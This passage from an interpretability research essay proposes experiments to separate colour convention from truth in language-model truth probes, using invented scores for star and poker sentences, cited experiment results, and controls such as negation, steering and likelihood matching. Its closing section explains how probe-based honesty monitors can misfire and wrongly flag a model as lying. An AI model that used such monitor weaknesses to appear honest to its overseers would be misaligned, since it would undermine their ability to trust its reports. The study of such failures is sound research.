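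No single requirement is enough. Readings may be accurate only because they track a property that coincides with truth. The claims that are true in a novel can be coherent with one another even if they are false in reality. Use is hard to test because nobody knows in general how a model should act on a belief. Marks and Tegmark's direction for likely text also steered answers about truth quite well, even though it was not a good guide to truth.

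A direction for "fits the colour convention" could be coherent, and the model could use it when writing about taps, but it would be inaccurate if applied to stars. The existing truth direction shared by many kinds of statement has a different weakness: it is more uniform than directions specific to one kind, but the model seems to use it less. When Ying and colleagues steered along the shared direction, the model became slightly worse at preferring correct answers, while steering along the specific directions made it better.

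### Four sentences about heat

To measure how much a convention contributes to a probe's score, researchers need sentences in which convention and truth vary independently. The layout below resembles the one Sturgeon and colleagues used for the beliefs of Darwin's time, but it replaces past opinion with today's colour convention. The scores are invented.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the convention | "A red-hot poker is hotter than a blue ice pack." **0.92** | "A red star is hotter than a blue star." **0.55** |
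| Goes against the convention | "A blue star is hotter than a red star." **0.60** | "A blue ice pack is hotter than a red-hot poker." **0.10** |

With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies three of the four correctly, so its accuracy is 75%. Its only mistake is to call the red star hotter. The average difference between true and false sentences is

$$\frac{0.92 + 0.60}{2} - \frac{0.55 + 0.10}{2} = 0.435$$

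and the average difference between sentences that fit the convention and sentences that don't is

$$\frac{0.92 + 0.55}{2} - \frac{0.60 + 0.10}{2} = 0.385$$

In this example, convention affects the score almost as much as truth does. The usual measure of probe quality would not show this, because both true sentences score higher than both false ones, which gives the probe a perfect 1.0 for ranking.

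Four sentences aren't enough to show that convention is responsible. The poker sentences differ by 0.82 and the star sentences by only 0.05, but the model might have learned less about stars than about pokers. Testing the same fact without colour words would help distinguish these explanations. Rigel is a blue-white star and Betelgeuse a much cooler red one. If "Rigel is hotter than Betelgeuse" scored 0.90 and its reversal 0.12 (these scores are also invented), the probe would evidently work on stars, and the colour words would be the likely reason for the small difference between the original star sentences. If the two scored 0.56 and 0.51, the convention might play no part in that small difference.

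The closest real experiment tests plausibility instead of convention, and logical validity instead of truth. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, gave models 1,280 arguments with two premises and a conclusion. In one argument, the premises are "All canines are cats" and "All canines are dogs", and the conclusion is "Some dogs are cats". The argument is valid in traditional logic, but its conclusion is false. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B when it answered without writing out its reasoning.

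| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 60.9% |
| Invalid argument | 67.5% | 98.0% |

The bias is the average of two differences, 100 − 60.9 for valid arguments and 98.0 − 67.5 for invalid ones, or about 0.35 on a scale where 1 means plausibility decides every verdict. When the model reasoned step by step, the bias fell to about 0.10. Questions about red stars may also be easier for models that reason before they answer, so researchers should test models with and without step-by-step reasoning.

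Bertolazzi and colleagues also found similar directions for "valid" and "plausible" in the two models they examined most closely, with cosine similarities of 0.53 to 0.64. Adding the plausibility direction changed the models' verdicts on validity. Part of the similarity could come from the format, because "valid" and "true" are both positive verdicts and the researchers took the activations just before the answer. Directions for two other binary tasks were much less similar to the validity direction, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. A study of colours should avoid this problem by taking activations from plain statements with no question after them.

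### Controls

A real test would need hundreds of carefully worded sentences in each cell. For example, some versions should say "a poker glowing red", because "red-hot" already contains the word "hot".

Researchers should record the likelihood the model assigns to each sentence and compare cells with similar likelihoods. They should also include negations, such as "A red star is not hotter than a blue star." This sentence is true but keeps the words in the conventional order, so a probe that responds only to the association should still score it like the false version without "not". *Social Priors* (2026) used this kind of check on models fine-tuned to accept different fictional worlds. In all twelve cases the researchers could test, negating claims about a model's own world lowered their scores, and negating claims about the other worlds raised them.

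Likelihood is only a rough guide to how often people assert something. Some models, including OLMo, which Haller and colleagues tested, have public training text. Researchers could count how many statements in that text describe blue stars as hotter and how many describe red as hot.

Researchers also need to rule out the possibility that a probe relies on clues in the text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of internal information only if it beats both always guessing the most common label and a classifier that sees only the text. Word counts can't separate the two star sentences, which contain the same words. A classifier that sees pairs of neighbouring words could, so researchers should test the probe on subjects and phrasings that it wasn't trained on. To check whether the probe is detecting the model's upcoming answer, they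 can compare its scores with the model's YES–NO scores for the same claims.

Testing other subjects, such as pitch with the cello and drum questions, would show whether the effect goes beyond heat. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), grammar probes trained on plausible sentences lost only 1.06 percentage points of accuracy, on average, on implausible ones. A truth probe that lost as little accuracy going from conventional to unconventional sentences would be fairly free of the problem.

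Testing in several languages helps because conventions differ between them, such as how people describe high notes or which colours they use for rising and falling share prices. Translation alone can weaken a truth probe, so the fair comparison is between conventional and unconventional sentences in the same language.

An opening phrase can show whether a claim is about a convention or about nature. For example, "By convention, red marks hot and blue marks cold" is true, but "By temperature in kelvins, red stars are hotter than blue stars" is false. If a probe scores both as true, it is probably responding to the association of red with hot and blue with cold. The opening phrase may also disturb the probe, so researchers should first check it on ordinary facts with similar openings. Sturgeon and colleagues did this for chat prompts and found that their probe still ranked true statements above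 false ones 92% of the time in the relevant layer of Llama and 99% in Qwen.

Steering tests whether the model uses the association when it answers. The experimenter steers the model's activations along the direction from cool paint colours to warm ones while it answers which of two stars is hotter. The steering should first be shown to change answers about paint, because otherwise the star result is uninformative. A random direction of the same length should have little effect on the paint or star answers. Asking which star is larger would show whether the colour words also affect unrelated answers.

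Researchers should also ask each question both ways, such as "Is the red star hotter?" and "Is the blue star hotter?", so that a general push towards "yes" cancels out. Yu and colleagues found that a steering direction built to favour correct answers gave a bigger boost to whichever answer the model already preferred, even when that answer was wrong. Researchers should therefore record the model's preference before steering.

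### What each hypothesis predicts

A large convention effect that remains after these controls would be evidence that the model uses one shared direction for association and fact. A small effect would be consistent with either separate directions or selection by context, so distinguishing them requires probes for temperature as well as truth. The table covers two temperature probes, one trained on paints and taps and the other on physical temperatures, both used to score a red star in a sentence about astronomy.

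| Hypothesis | Steering along the paint direction | Probe trained on paints and taps | Probe trained on physical temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | changes answers about paint and stars | rates the red star as hot | also rates it as hotter than the model's answer implies |
| Separate directions | changes answers about paint only | rates the red star as hot | rates it as cooler than a blue star |
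| Selection by context | changes answers about paint only | finds little or no warmth | rates it as cooler than a blue star |

The results could still mislead. Even water and thermometer readings barely shared a direction in Cowley and colleagues' experiment, so researchers should check that the paint direction at least changes answers about kettles or stoves before treating its failure on stars as evidence of separate directions. The third row also depends on not finding the conventional reading, so researchers would need to search several layers and word positions before concluding that it is gone.

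These distinctions matter when probes are used to check a model's honesty or knowledge. With the invented scores, a monitor set at 0.5 would treat "a red star is hotter than a blue star" as something the model believes. A threshold of 0.65 would flag that sentence, but also the correct statement about the blue star. An auditor could conclude that the model has a false belief about stars, or that it is lying when it gives the right answer, even though the probe has only detected the model's familiarity with the convention of marking hot taps red.
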